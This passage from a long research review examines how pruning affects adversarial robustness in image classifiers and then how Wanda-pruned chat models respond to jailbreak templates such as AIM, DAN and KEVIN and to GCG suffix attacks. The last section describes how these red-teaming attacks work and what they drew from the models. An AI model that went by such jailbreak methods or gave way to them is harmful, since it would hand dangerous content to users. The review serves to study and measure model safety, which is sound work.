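| 90% | 49.5 | 47.7 | 45.6 |
| 95% | 48.7 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| 99% | 41.7 | 34.1 | 24.6 |

At 99% sparsity, HYDRA was 10 points below the dense network and 17 points above the compact one. With random starting scores, it reached only about 45% at 90% sparsity, less than magnitude pruning. Removing whole filters did far more damage. Magnitude pruning of half the filters cut robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7%, and HYDRA recovered only about three points of the loss.

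Sehwag and colleagues also pruned networks whose robustness they could prove. An algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output over every perturbation within the budget, and an image counts toward verified accuracy only if the bounds show that no such perturbation can change its label. With a budget of 2/255, the verified accuracy of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was 45.5% when dense, 47.0% at 90% sparsity and 39.4% at 99%. The small rise at 90% may mean that the pruned network was easier to verify, not that it was harder to fool. Weak attacks cannot explain the pruned network's surviving robustness, because verified accuracy holds against any attack within the budget.

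In another experiment, they took a VGG16 trained only on clean images, with 0% accuracy under PGD, and searched for a mask that kept the half of its weights that best resisted attack. Without changing any weight, they found a subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy. Training a mask on attacked images is evidently a form of adversarial training, which makes it harder to credit sparsity itself when a pruned network is robust.

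### Dividing the weights between layers

HYDRA prunes every layer to the same sparsity, which can leave small layers with too few weights. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters and 1,728 weights. At 99% sparsity it would keep 17 weights, so at least 47 of the filters would be empty, while the largest layers would each keep more than 20,000.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, addressed this with HARP, which learns how many weights each layer keeps as well as which ones. HARP adds a trainable number for each layer that sets the share it keeps, and a penalty when the whole network is too large:

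$$\gamma \cdot \max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{weights allowed}} - 1,\; 0\right\}$$

The penalty is $2\gamma$ for a network that keeps 3% of its weights when the target is 1%. HARP starts with a small $\gamma$ so that training favours robustness at first, then raises $\gamma$ in steps until the network reaches its target size. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the target share of its weights, so HARP cannot delete a whole layer.

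Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two parts separately and together on a ResNet-18. At 99% sparsity, learning only the layer sizes gave 46.6% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, learning only the scores gave 43.7%, and learning both gave 50.4%. At 99.9% sparsity, learning only the scores did better than learning only the layer sizes (35.9% versus 27.5%), and learning both was again best, at 39.4%.

### The benchmark

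These figures come from different training recipes and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and identified 26 adversarial pruning methods. The original papers tested only nine of these methods with AutoAttack, partly because some papers were older than the attack. Three papers used PGD with fewer than ten steps, and only HYDRA's paper tested more than one perturbation budget.

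They had runnable code for 11 methods and used it to prune ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). With three sparsity levels for each combination, this came to 168 models, a few of which failed to train on SVHN. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test sets.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with unstructured pruning. Besides the methods above, it includes PwoA, which fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust dense one instead of training it on attacked images, and FlyingBird, which deletes and restores weights during adversarial training. LAMP is a formula that assigns a sparsity to each layer without extra training.

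| Method | Dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 |
| ADMM method of Ye and colleagues | 44.42 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |

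For the four methods with a dense figure for comparison, pruning to 90% sparsity lowered the result by 0.7 to 4.1 points. HARP beat HYDRA by 2.1 points at this sparsity, but its dense network was 2.6 points better before pruning. The quality of the original adversarial training therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between these two pruning methods.

The pruning method mattered far more at 99% sparsity than at 90%. HARP and PwoA started from the same dense network and tied at 90%, but they were more than 16 points apart at 99%. This may be because PwoA fine-tunes without attacked images, or because it prunes every layer to the same sparsity.

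HARP and FlyingBird were the only unstructured methods above 40% robust accuracy at the highest sparsity on CIFAR-10, and both adjust the sparsity of each layer. LAMP gives more direct evidence that this adjustment helps, because it changes only how magnitude pruning divides the weights among layers. At 99% sparsity, this change raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points on ResNet-18 and 5.6 on VGG16. Piras and colleagues note that some complicated methods did worse than this simple one, and that few papers had compared their methods with plain magnitude pruning.

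The benchmark also shows that weaker attacks had made the methods look more robust than they were. Where a paper had reported only PGD results, its figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's AutoAttack results. The largest gap was for TwinRep at 90% sparsity, which fell from 49.3% in the original paper to 42.9% in the benchmark. The attacks were not the only difference, since Piras and colleagues also retrained the models and sometimes had to compare slightly different sparsities. But the gaps are as large as the entire loss of robustness from pruning to 90%, so comparing PGD results for one network with AutoAttack results for another could easily reverse a conclusion.

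The ranking of pruning methods also changed with the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust to small perturbations and HYDRA to large ones, while FlyingBird led mainly in a narrow range around the usual budget of 8/255.

### When a pruned network beats its original

On CIFAR-10, the benchmark allows 48 comparisons between a pruned network and its dense original, including networks with whole filters removed. The pruned network had higher robust accuracy in only one of them, HYDRA's VGG16, with 42.8% when dense and 43.8% at 90% sparsity. On SVHN, the pruned network was more robust in 9 of 35 comparisons. The clearest example is HARP's ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy rose from 42.1% when dense to 45.4% at 90% sparsity and 46.0% at 95%, then fell to 34.4% at 99%.

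The SVHN wins are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because six of the nine were against that same dense network, which was not a strong baseline. HYDRA's dense ResNet-18 reached 44.7% on SVHN, only 0.7 points below HARP's pruned network at 90% sparsity. In one of the other three wins, the ADMM method raised robust accuracy by half a point, but clean accuracy fell from 79% to 62%.

The pruned networks also had extra training. HARP chooses the mask over 20 epochs and fine-tunes for 100 more, all on attacked images, and the benchmark's dense figures were measured before those 120 epochs. A dense network with the same additional training would be a better control. Sparsity could still have helped. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022), which introduced FlyingBird, proposes that sparsity limits robust overfitting, in which long adversarial training improves robustness on the training images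 but reduces it on new ones.

The HYDRA paper reports a similar gain on SVHN, where pruning a wide residual network to 90% sparsity raised its accuracy under PGD from 60.1% to 62.8%. More than one study has found occasional improvements at moderate sparsity, but on CIFAR-10 a small loss is much more common.

### Newer methods and harder tasks

Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *S2AP* to make the choice of mask more stable. In HYDRA and HARP, a tiny change in scores can swap a weight just above the cut-off for one just below it, and many such swaps can make the loss jump. S2AP first shifts all the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss. It calculates the gradient at this worse point, then applies the resulting update to the original scores. This favours masks that stay robust when the scores change a little. S2AP applies the same idea to the remaining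 weights during fine-tuning.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, S2AP raised HARP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.5% to 50.3% at 90% sparsity and from 42.2% to 43.0% at 99%. The gains for HYDRA were 0.5 and 1.1 points, within the variation between runs. Results on SVHN were erratic. S2AP lowered the robust accuracy of a wide residual network pruned with HYDRA by 5 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 11 at 99%.

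In the S2AP experiments, unmodified HARP lost about seven points between 90% and 99% sparsity, whereas in the benchmark it lost nothing. The S2AP experiments used a different form of adversarial training, called TRADES, so HARP's stability in the benchmark may depend on the training recipe.

Piras, Zhao and colleagues also measured robustness before fine-tuning. HARP's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity had 49.4% robust accuracy before fine-tuning and 49.5% after, so choosing the mask on attacked images had already preserved nearly all of the final robustness. Fine-tuning mattered more under heavier pruning, raising the robust accuracy of HARP's VGG16 at 99% sparsity from 24.2% to 41.4%.

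Pruning 99% of the weights with little loss of robustness is possible only on small tasks such as CIFAR-10, and networks trained on larger image collections can be pruned much less. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, HARP's robust accuracy with a 50-layer residual network fell from 33.0% at 80% sparsity to 24.1% at 90% and 12.9% at 99%. S2AP raised these figures to 34.6%, 25.6% and 15.8%. HYDRA's paper reports a similar decline under PGD at a budget of 4/255, from 32.0% for the dense network to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and 13.0% at 99%.

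Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. The S2AP paper tentatively claims the first adversarial pruning of a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Pruned with HYDRA, its vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, had 26.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20% sparsity and 25.3% at 40%. Adding S2AP raised these figures by 1.4 and 1.1 points. The transformer's clean accuracy was only about 64%, compared with about 81% for the ResNet-18s, and it was not tested beyond moderate sparsity. The experiment omitted HARP because HARP's method of setting each layer's sparsity would need a redesign for transformers.

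## How does removing weights change sensitivity to small perturbations?

A network's weights limit how much a small change to an image can grow on its way to the output. Removing weights can lower that limit, but it can also weaken the signal that separates one class from another, which makes the prediction easier to change.

### A linear classifier

The simplest classifier is a single neuron that picks one of two classes by the sign of its output, the score. As in the example of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who may change every input by up to $\epsilon$ moves each one according to the sign of its weight. Together these changes shift the score by

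$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead, the best attack points along the weight vector and shifts the score by $\epsilon\,\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

The attack succeeds if the shift is larger than the original score, so robustness depends on the size of the score relative to the norm. Guo and colleagues made this precise for two equally common classes that the classifier gets right equally often, with accuracy $t$:

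$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes, $r_2$ is the average perturbation that DeepFool needs, and $r_\infty$ is accuracy under FGSM. Suppose there are four inputs with weights (3, 1, 1, 1), and the class averages differ by (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Pruning the three small weights has opposite effects on the two ratios:

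| | Dense (3, 1, 1, 1) | Pruned (3, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, $w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 3 |
| Signal over that sum | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Euclidean norm | 3.46 | 3 |
| Signal over that norm | 1.04 | 1.0 |

Pruning makes the classifier harder to fool when the attacker may change every input a little, but slightly easier to fool under a Euclidean budget. The ideal weights under a Euclidean budget are proportional to the class differences, so they use all four inputs. They would give a ratio of 1.06, and the dense classifier is already close to that. Guo and colleagues saw the same small loss in a linear classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, where removing a third of the weights reduced the average DeepFool perturbation from 2.010 to 2.001.

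The gain under the other budget depends on which weights are removed. When each weight has the same sign as its class difference, the signal divided by the sum of absolute weights is a weighted average of the differences. Removing a weight raises this average only if its input's class difference is smaller than the average. If the differences were (0.2, 1, 1, 1), the same pruning would lower the ratio from 0.6 to 0.2.

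The formula for $r_\infty$ also gives only an upper bound, which is often too loose to be useful. With perfect clean accuracy and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it caps the example's accuracy under attack at 300% before pruning and 500% after. The exact expression for the shift, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, is better evidence that sparsity can help.

### The theorem for deep networks

For a deep network, the counterpart of the norm is the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Guo and colleagues start from an existing guarantee. Let $g_{\hat y}(x)$ be the score of the predicted class for image $x$, $g_k(x)$ the score of another class, and $L^k$ the Lipschitz constant of the difference between them near $x$. No perturbation smaller than

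$$\gamma = \min_{k \ne \hat y} \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L^k}$$

can change the prediction. A lead of 2 points and a constant of 10, for example, guarantee safety up to a perturbation of 0.2.

Their theorem concerns the denominator. It applies to fully connected networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs (ReLU networks), and they expect it to extend to convolutional ones. Suppose a random mask deletes each weight in hidden layer $j$ independently with probability $\alpha_j$. Averaged over the possible masks, the Lipschitz constant satisfies

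$$\mathbb{E}[L^k] \le c\,\big(1 - \eta(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{d-1})\big)$$

where $c$ depends on the dense weights and $\eta$ grows with the sparsity of every layer. More sparsity therefore lowers the ceiling on the average Lipschitz constant.

This is weaker support for pruning than it first appears, because practical methods don't delete weights at random and an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds rises. The guaranteed reduction is also tiny for networks of ordinary width, because the proof derives $\eta$ from the chance that the mask leaves every neuron in the last hidden layer without an active input. In LeNet-300-100, that layer has 100 neurons with 300 inputs each. At 90% sparsity, even if half of those inputs were already inactive, the chance that a given neuron has no active input left would be $0.95^{300}$, or about two in ten million, and $\eta$ depends on this happening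 to all 100 neurons at once.

The theorem also leaves out the numerator of $\gamma$. Halving every weight in the last layer halves the Lipschitz constant, but it also halves the predicted class's lead, so the safe distance stays the same. A lower Lipschitz constant helps only if the lead shrinks by a smaller proportion. Retraining also changes the surviving weights, and therefore the constant $c$. The gains that Guo's group measured in deep networks are therefore better evidence than the theorem meant to explain those gains.

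### A guarantee for fixed weights

In October 2025, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, proved a result that holds for any choice of deleted weights. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses actions to collect reward. The attacker alters what the policy observes by up to $\epsilon$, and the theorem limits how much reward the attack can cost:

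$$\text{reward lost} \le C\,\epsilon \prod_{l} \min\left\{\|W_l\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1\,\|W_l\|_\infty}\right\}$$

The product runs over the layers. $\|W_l\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. $\|W_l\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and $\|W_l\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum. $C$ combines the constants that pruning does not change. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so it cannot increase the bound.

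The result assumes a feedforward network, scattered weight deletions, and actions drawn from either a softmax or a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread. It also assumes that the remaining weights don't change, but Pedley and colleagues note that training can enlarge them again. They leave the removal of whole neurons to future work.

Even with fixed weights, only the bound has to fall. Consider a layer that loses one weight:

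$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the −1 lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.73 but raises the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input from 1.41 to 1.62. This happens because the original matrix stretches every direction equally, and the deletion makes the stretching unequal. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that a sharper bound, based on the network's sensitivity at each input, need not fall with pruning.

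The theorem also covers only the reward lost to the attack, not the reward that remains. A network with no weights left ignores its observations, so an attacker cannot affect it, but it cannot do the task either. Pedley and colleagues therefore split the total shortfall under attack into three parts: the dense policy's shortfall without an attack, the shortfall added by pruning, and the shortfall added by attacking the pruned policy. Pruning increases the second part and lowers the bound on the third, so they expect the best results at some intermediate sparsity.

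The tests covered three simulated robots, with five training runs per setting and four kinds of attack. At the best sparsity for each robot, magnitude pruning increased the average reward under attack by 23% to 26% over a dense policy trained to resist attacks. But those sparsities, which ranged from 30% to 90%, were chosen using the same results, which inflates the gains. Random pruning did better on this measure for all three robots, with gains of 33% to 37%. Results also varied widely between runs. In its worst runs, the magnitude-pruned policy for one walking robot earned only 53% of the dense baseline's reward under attack.

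### When the remaining weight is concentrated

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about structured sparsity. It examines two properties that make a layer easy to compress. The first is that a few rows (neurons or filters) hold most of the weight, so the other rows can be removed. The second is that a few singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, are much larger than the rest, so the matrix is close to a low-rank one.

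A layer with fewer nonzero weights can amplify a perturbation more than another layer with the same Frobenius norm. For example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1.41, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 1.41. The matrix diag(1, 1) passes both of its inputs through unchanged, so it never makes a perturbation longer. But diag(1.41, 0) amplifies the first input and discards the second, so an attacker who perturbs only the first input can make the perturbation 1.41 times as long.

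For a layer with $h$ rows and columns, the general bound on this worst-case amplification is

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k_\sigma}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $k_\sigma$ is the number of dominant singular values, and $\epsilon_\sigma$ is the share of the total that lies in the others. $\beta_\sigma$ measures how unequal the dominant values are, so it is 0.3 if the smallest is 70% of the largest. Amplification can be greater when the total weight is larger, when fewer directions share it, and when they share it less equally. The bound is exact for diag(1, 1), where it is 1, and too high for diag(1.41, 0), where it is 2.

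An appendix adds a lower bound on amplification, which concentration also raises. If all but $k_\sigma$ singular values are zero, the amplification is at least $\|W\|_F / \sqrt{k_\sigma}$. This gives exactly 1 and 1.41 for the two example layers. For a whole network there is only an upper bound, because amplification builds up across layers only if the output of one layer points in a direction that the next layer also stretches. In a test on handwritten digits, the network bound rose and fell with the extra loss an attack caused, but it was about ten times too high.

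The conflict with the earlier theorems is smaller than it looks, because they assume that the remaining weights stay fixed after pruning. Deleting a row from a fixed matrix never increases its worst-case amplification. For example, pruning diag(1, 1) gives diag(1, 0), which still amplifies by at most 1. The extra sensitivity appears if training then enlarges the surviving weight to 1.41 to make up for the lost one. Most structured pruning of image classifiers includes this further training.

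### Experiments on concentration

The researchers fine-tuned two image transformers with a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero. They then attacked the networks with one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, at a quarter of the usual budget. The table gives accuracy in percent. ViT is a standard vision transformer, and Swin is a variant that processes an image in shifting windows.

| Strength of penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
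|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

Swin is the clearer case, since it lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. A weak penalty did little harm to either network. These networks had become easier to compress but still contained their small rows, so the table measures the effect of concentrating weight, not of deleting it.

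In fully connected networks, the researchers held each layer's Frobenius norm constant during training, so only how the weight was distributed could change, and robustness still fell. To check the mechanism, they examined perturbations across 100 images. Those against an ordinary network spread over all 20 leading directions examined, while those against a compressible network clustered in a few. In one example, PGD converged on a dominant direction by its sixth step. An attack without gradient access also found such a direction, after about 200 steps.

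Adversarial training did not remove the problem. An 18-layer residual network trained from the start on CIFAR-10, with attacked images making up half of each batch, became more robust overall, but stronger row penalties still reduced its robustness by a similar proportion at the full budget of 8/255. In another test, after ten epochs of fine-tuning on various mixtures of clean and attacked images, an ordinary network kept a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than a compressible one.

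They then deleted filters from adversarially trained networks. The compressible network never performed as well as the unpruned ordinary network, but its performance fell much less as they removed more filters. A developer who plans to remove many filters may therefore prefer the compressible network. Fine-tuning after pruning also caused robust accuracy to fall much faster than clean accuracy as pruning increased, even when the fine-tuning included attacked images.

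*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* also suggests that some adversarial pruning methods may work by reducing worst-case amplification under the maximum norm. Networks pruned with HARP had smaller amplification than a baseline, although HARP doesn't explicitly control it. That baseline had only standard training, so HARP's adversarial training may explain the difference. But grouped kernel pruning, a structured method without adversarial training, also gave smaller amplification than its baseline, standard filter pruning.

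Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*. They attribute fragility in neural networks generally to how the networks compress features, so their explanation doesn't depend on pruning.

### Badly conditioned layers

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, tried to explain why robustness first rises with sparsity and then falls. They accept that moderate sparsity lowers the Lipschitz constant. At high sparsity, they argue, a different quantity takes over, the condition number:

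$$\kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}$$

The condition number $\kappa$ of a weight matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For a single linear layer, a perturbation that changes the input by 1% can change the output by up to $\kappa$ percent. Heavy pruning can set every weight in a row or column to zero, which makes the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite.

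A large condition number is dangerous when the useful part of an image lies in a direction that the layer shrinks. The layer diag(1, 0.01), for example, has a condition number of 100, but it amplifies perturbations no more than diag(1, 1) does. If an image enters only through the second input, with size 1, its output has size 0.01. A perturbation of 0.05 to the first input then produces an output of size 0.05, five times as large. The condition number therefore accounts for the possibility that pruning weakens the signal, which the Lipschitz theorems leave out.

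The central theorem of Feng and colleagues does not establish that this happens in pruned networks. It states that

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W)$$

or equivalently that $L$ is at most $2\kappa(W)\|W\|$. But for a linear layer $L$ is already at most $2\|W\|$, and $\kappa$ is never less than 1. Including the condition number only loosens the bound, so the theorem cannot show that a high condition number makes a network fragile.

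Their experiment is more informative. They trained sparse wide residual networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with and without a penalty meant to keep the condition number low. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 49.9% to 54.1% at 90% sparsity and from 45.6% to 53.5% at 95%. The larger gain at higher sparsity fits their explanation. However, the penalty acts on each layer's Frobenius norm, and shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor lowers that norm without changing the condition number. Some of the benefit could therefore come simply from limiting weight size.

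As evidence that moderate sparsity helps, Feng and colleagues also report that their method's accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% for the dense network to 72.8% at 90% sparsity. This evidence is weak because their main results table lists only 57.6% for the same architecture, dataset and sparsity.

### Which kinds of sparsity the theory favours

Scattered sparsity has the best theoretical support when the budget limits the change to each input value, as the usual 8/255 budget does. A layer's worst-case amplification under such a budget is its largest row sum of absolute weights, and deleting weights can never increase this sum. Sparse rows keep an advantage even if retraining restores their Euclidean norm. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a norm of 2, but their absolute weights add up to 4 and 2 respectively. In line with this, *On the Interaction of Compressibility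 and Adversarial Robustness* found experimentally that a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few rows, but not the harm from concentrating singular values.

The case that sparsity reduces sensitivity is weaker when perturbations are limited by their Euclidean norm. The linear theory predicts no robustness gain from sparsity, and deleting a single weight can increase a layer's amplification. Guo and colleagues found that DeepFool required larger perturbations to fool moderately sparse deep networks, a result that remains largely unexplained.

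The theory gives the weakest support for removing filters or reducing rank, at least when retraining follows. This agrees with the large loss of robustness that Sehwag and colleagues found after removing half of a network's filters. The theory does not rule out the small gains that Jordao and Pedrini reported after removing 10%, since the two transformers lost little robustness under a weak penalty.

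None of the theorems gives a sparsity level at which to stop pruning. The bounds from Guo's and Pedley's groups keep improving until no weights are left, because neither accounts for how the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks as weights are removed. The point at which further pruning starts to reduce robustness therefore has to be found by experiment, and it varies widely. Without the penalty, the networks of Feng and colleagues lost about four points of robust accuracy between 90% and 95% sparsity, while HARP's benchmark network lost nothing between 90% and 99%.

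Wanda, the pruning method used in the 2024 study of chat models, deletes scattered weights without retraining, so it belongs to the more favourable case. But all of these bounds apply only to perturbations of limited size, and jailbreaks have no such limit.

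## What happened when pruned language models were tested on jailbreaks?

Hasan and colleagues presented the main experiment at a workshop on analysing language models in November 2024. They found that light pruning made Llama-2 Chat refuse more jailbreak prompts than the unpruned model did, but slightly heavier pruning made it refuse fewer.

### The models, prompts and judge

The researchers tested three open models with about seven billion weights each. Llama-2 Chat had the most safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 had none of that reinforcement learning. Vicuna is an earlier LLaMA model fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

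These models are stacks of blocks. In each block, attention layers let each token draw information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then process each token separately. Hasan and colleagues used Wanda to prune the attention layers to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity and left the MLP layers unpruned.

The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime and other security threats, hate speech, substance abuse and dangerous practices, and unlawful activities. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. One template, KEVIN, tells the model to answer as an amoral user of the forum 4chan. When this template was used to ask for combinations of substances with intensified effects, the unpruned Llama-2 Chat suggested several dangerous mixtures. The version with 20% attention sparsity stayed in character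 but refused.

The judge was a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on 150 hand-labelled responses. It agreed with the human labels on all 59 validation examples, but with so few examples, its true error rate could still be about 5%. Hasan and colleagues also picked these examples by hand to cover every category and template, so the examples may not be typical.

A judge's errors distort the comparison only if they are more common for one model than for another, which can happen for trivial reasons. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of small language models with whole layers removed, the refusal detector at first missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. After fixing this, the researchers checked the detector on 240 sampled responses, which one of them labelled without knowing which model had produced each one. The detector agreed with 92% of the labels.

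### Refusals at each sparsity

Hasan and colleagues report that pruning raised Llama-2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5 percentage points across the five categories. The rise calculated from their detailed results is smaller. The table below shows the percentage of tasks refused in those results, averaged over the categories.

| Template | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 61.8 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 62.2 |
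| CHARACTER | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 54.2 |
| CODE | 55.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 36.4 |
| DAN | 41.8 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| GAME | 30.7 | 32.9 | 26.7 | 10.2 |
| KEVIN | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| PERSONGPT | 72.4 | 72.0 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| SIM | 87.1 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 86.2 |
| TOMNJERRY | 48.0 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| TRANSLATOR | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of the ten | 62.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 57.7 |
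| No template | 85.8 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 86.7 |

At 20% sparsity, refusals rose by an average of 6.4 points. They rose for nine of the ten templates, but AIM alone accounted for a third of the total gain, and without it the average is 4.7 points. If the ten templates are treated as a sample of all the templates an attacker might use, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 1 to 12 points. The rise is therefore probably not due to the particular templates chosen, although its size is uncertain. The gain at 20% is also the best result of the three sparsities, and picking the best after seeing the results tends to exaggerate an effect.

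The fall in refusals at 30% comes from three templates. Refusals dropped by 19 points for CODE, 20 for GAME and 31 for TOMNJERRY, but rose by about 3 points on average for the other seven. Hasan and colleagues found that every model, dense or pruned, gave less informative and less malicious answers to the most complex templates, such as GAME and TOMNJERRY. Because their judge counts a useless answer as a successful jailbreak, some of the fall may come from a confused model that neither refused nor helped. Separate counts of incomplete and correct answers would show whether it does.

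Vicuna also refused more often at up to 20% sparsity. Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, hardly changed, and in some categories it refused none of the tasks. Hasan and colleagues concluded that the improvement is proportional to a model's initial safety, and that pruning may intensify the effects of safety training.

Three models are too few to establish that initially safer models gain more from pruning. If the gains were unrelated to initial safety, they would still fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the models also differ in their original training data. Within Llama-2 Chat, the pattern is reversed. Misinformation, the category it refused least often before pruning (38.0%), gained the most at 20% sparsity, 8.4 points, while hate speech started at 69.6% and gained 4.7 points.

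*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides somewhat better support. It pruned weights to reduce harmful output, then attacked the models by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer. Refusals increased in models with alignment training and decreased in models without it. This fits the contrast between Llama-2 and Mistral, but the paper chose weights specifically to reduce harmful output, whereas Wanda removes weights that matter little to the model's output in general.

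### How much of each model the pruning removed

The sparsity figures apply only to the attention layers, so they overstate how much of the model was deleted. In Llama-2 7B, each block has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. The attention share is

$$\frac{4 \times 4096^2}{4 \times 4096^2 + 3 \times 4096 \times 11008} = \frac{67.1 \text{ million}}{202.4 \text{ million}} \approx 33\%$$

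Pruning 20% of the attention weights removes about 7% of the weights in the blocks. Pruning 10% removes about 3%, and pruning 30%, the setting where refusals fell, removes about 10%. The pruned weights are also the attention weights with the lowest Wanda scores, so removing them affects the model's output less than you would expect from their number. Most of the image classifiers in the vision studies lost between 50% and 99% of their weights.

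The same settings removed even less of Mistral, which has smaller attention matrices and larger MLP matrices. Attention accounts for only about 19% of the weights in Mistral's blocks, so 20% attention sparsity removes about 4% of the block weights. Some of the difference between Llama-2 and Mistral could come from Mistral losing fewer weights rather than from the models' safety training.

Hasan and colleagues also tried pruning only the MLP layers and pruning all layers, and found that pruning attention improved safety the most. But comparing the three at the same percentage is not a fair test of where to prune, because at 20% sparsity, MLP pruning removes twice as many weights as attention pruning, and pruning all layers removes three times as many. Attention pruning became harmful when it removed about 10% of the block weights, so the other two may have done worse only because they removed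 too many. To remove the same number of weights, 20% attention sparsity should be compared with 10% MLP sparsity or about 7% sparsity across all layers.

### The GCG and AdvBench tests

The ten templates are fixed texts that were written without knowledge of the pruned models. GCG is a harder test because it searches for a new suffix for each model and request. Hasan and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps on each of the first ten AdvBench requests and labelled the answers by hand. They also put AdvBench requests into their own templates. The table shows both sets of results for Llama-2 Chat. It also gives two p-values for the difference between pruned and dense models under GCG.

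| Attention sparsity | GCG successes out of 10 | Reported p-value | Fisher's exact test | AdvBench prompts not refused, out of 5,720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | – | – | 21 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 25 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not reported |

They describe the result at 30% as a statistically significant improvement. Their p-values match those of a standard test for comparing two proportions, which relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large samples. Fisher's exact test needs no such approximation. It takes the four successes among the twenty attacks as given, and asks how often all four would land on the same model if pruning made no difference:

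$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = 2 \times \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.09$$

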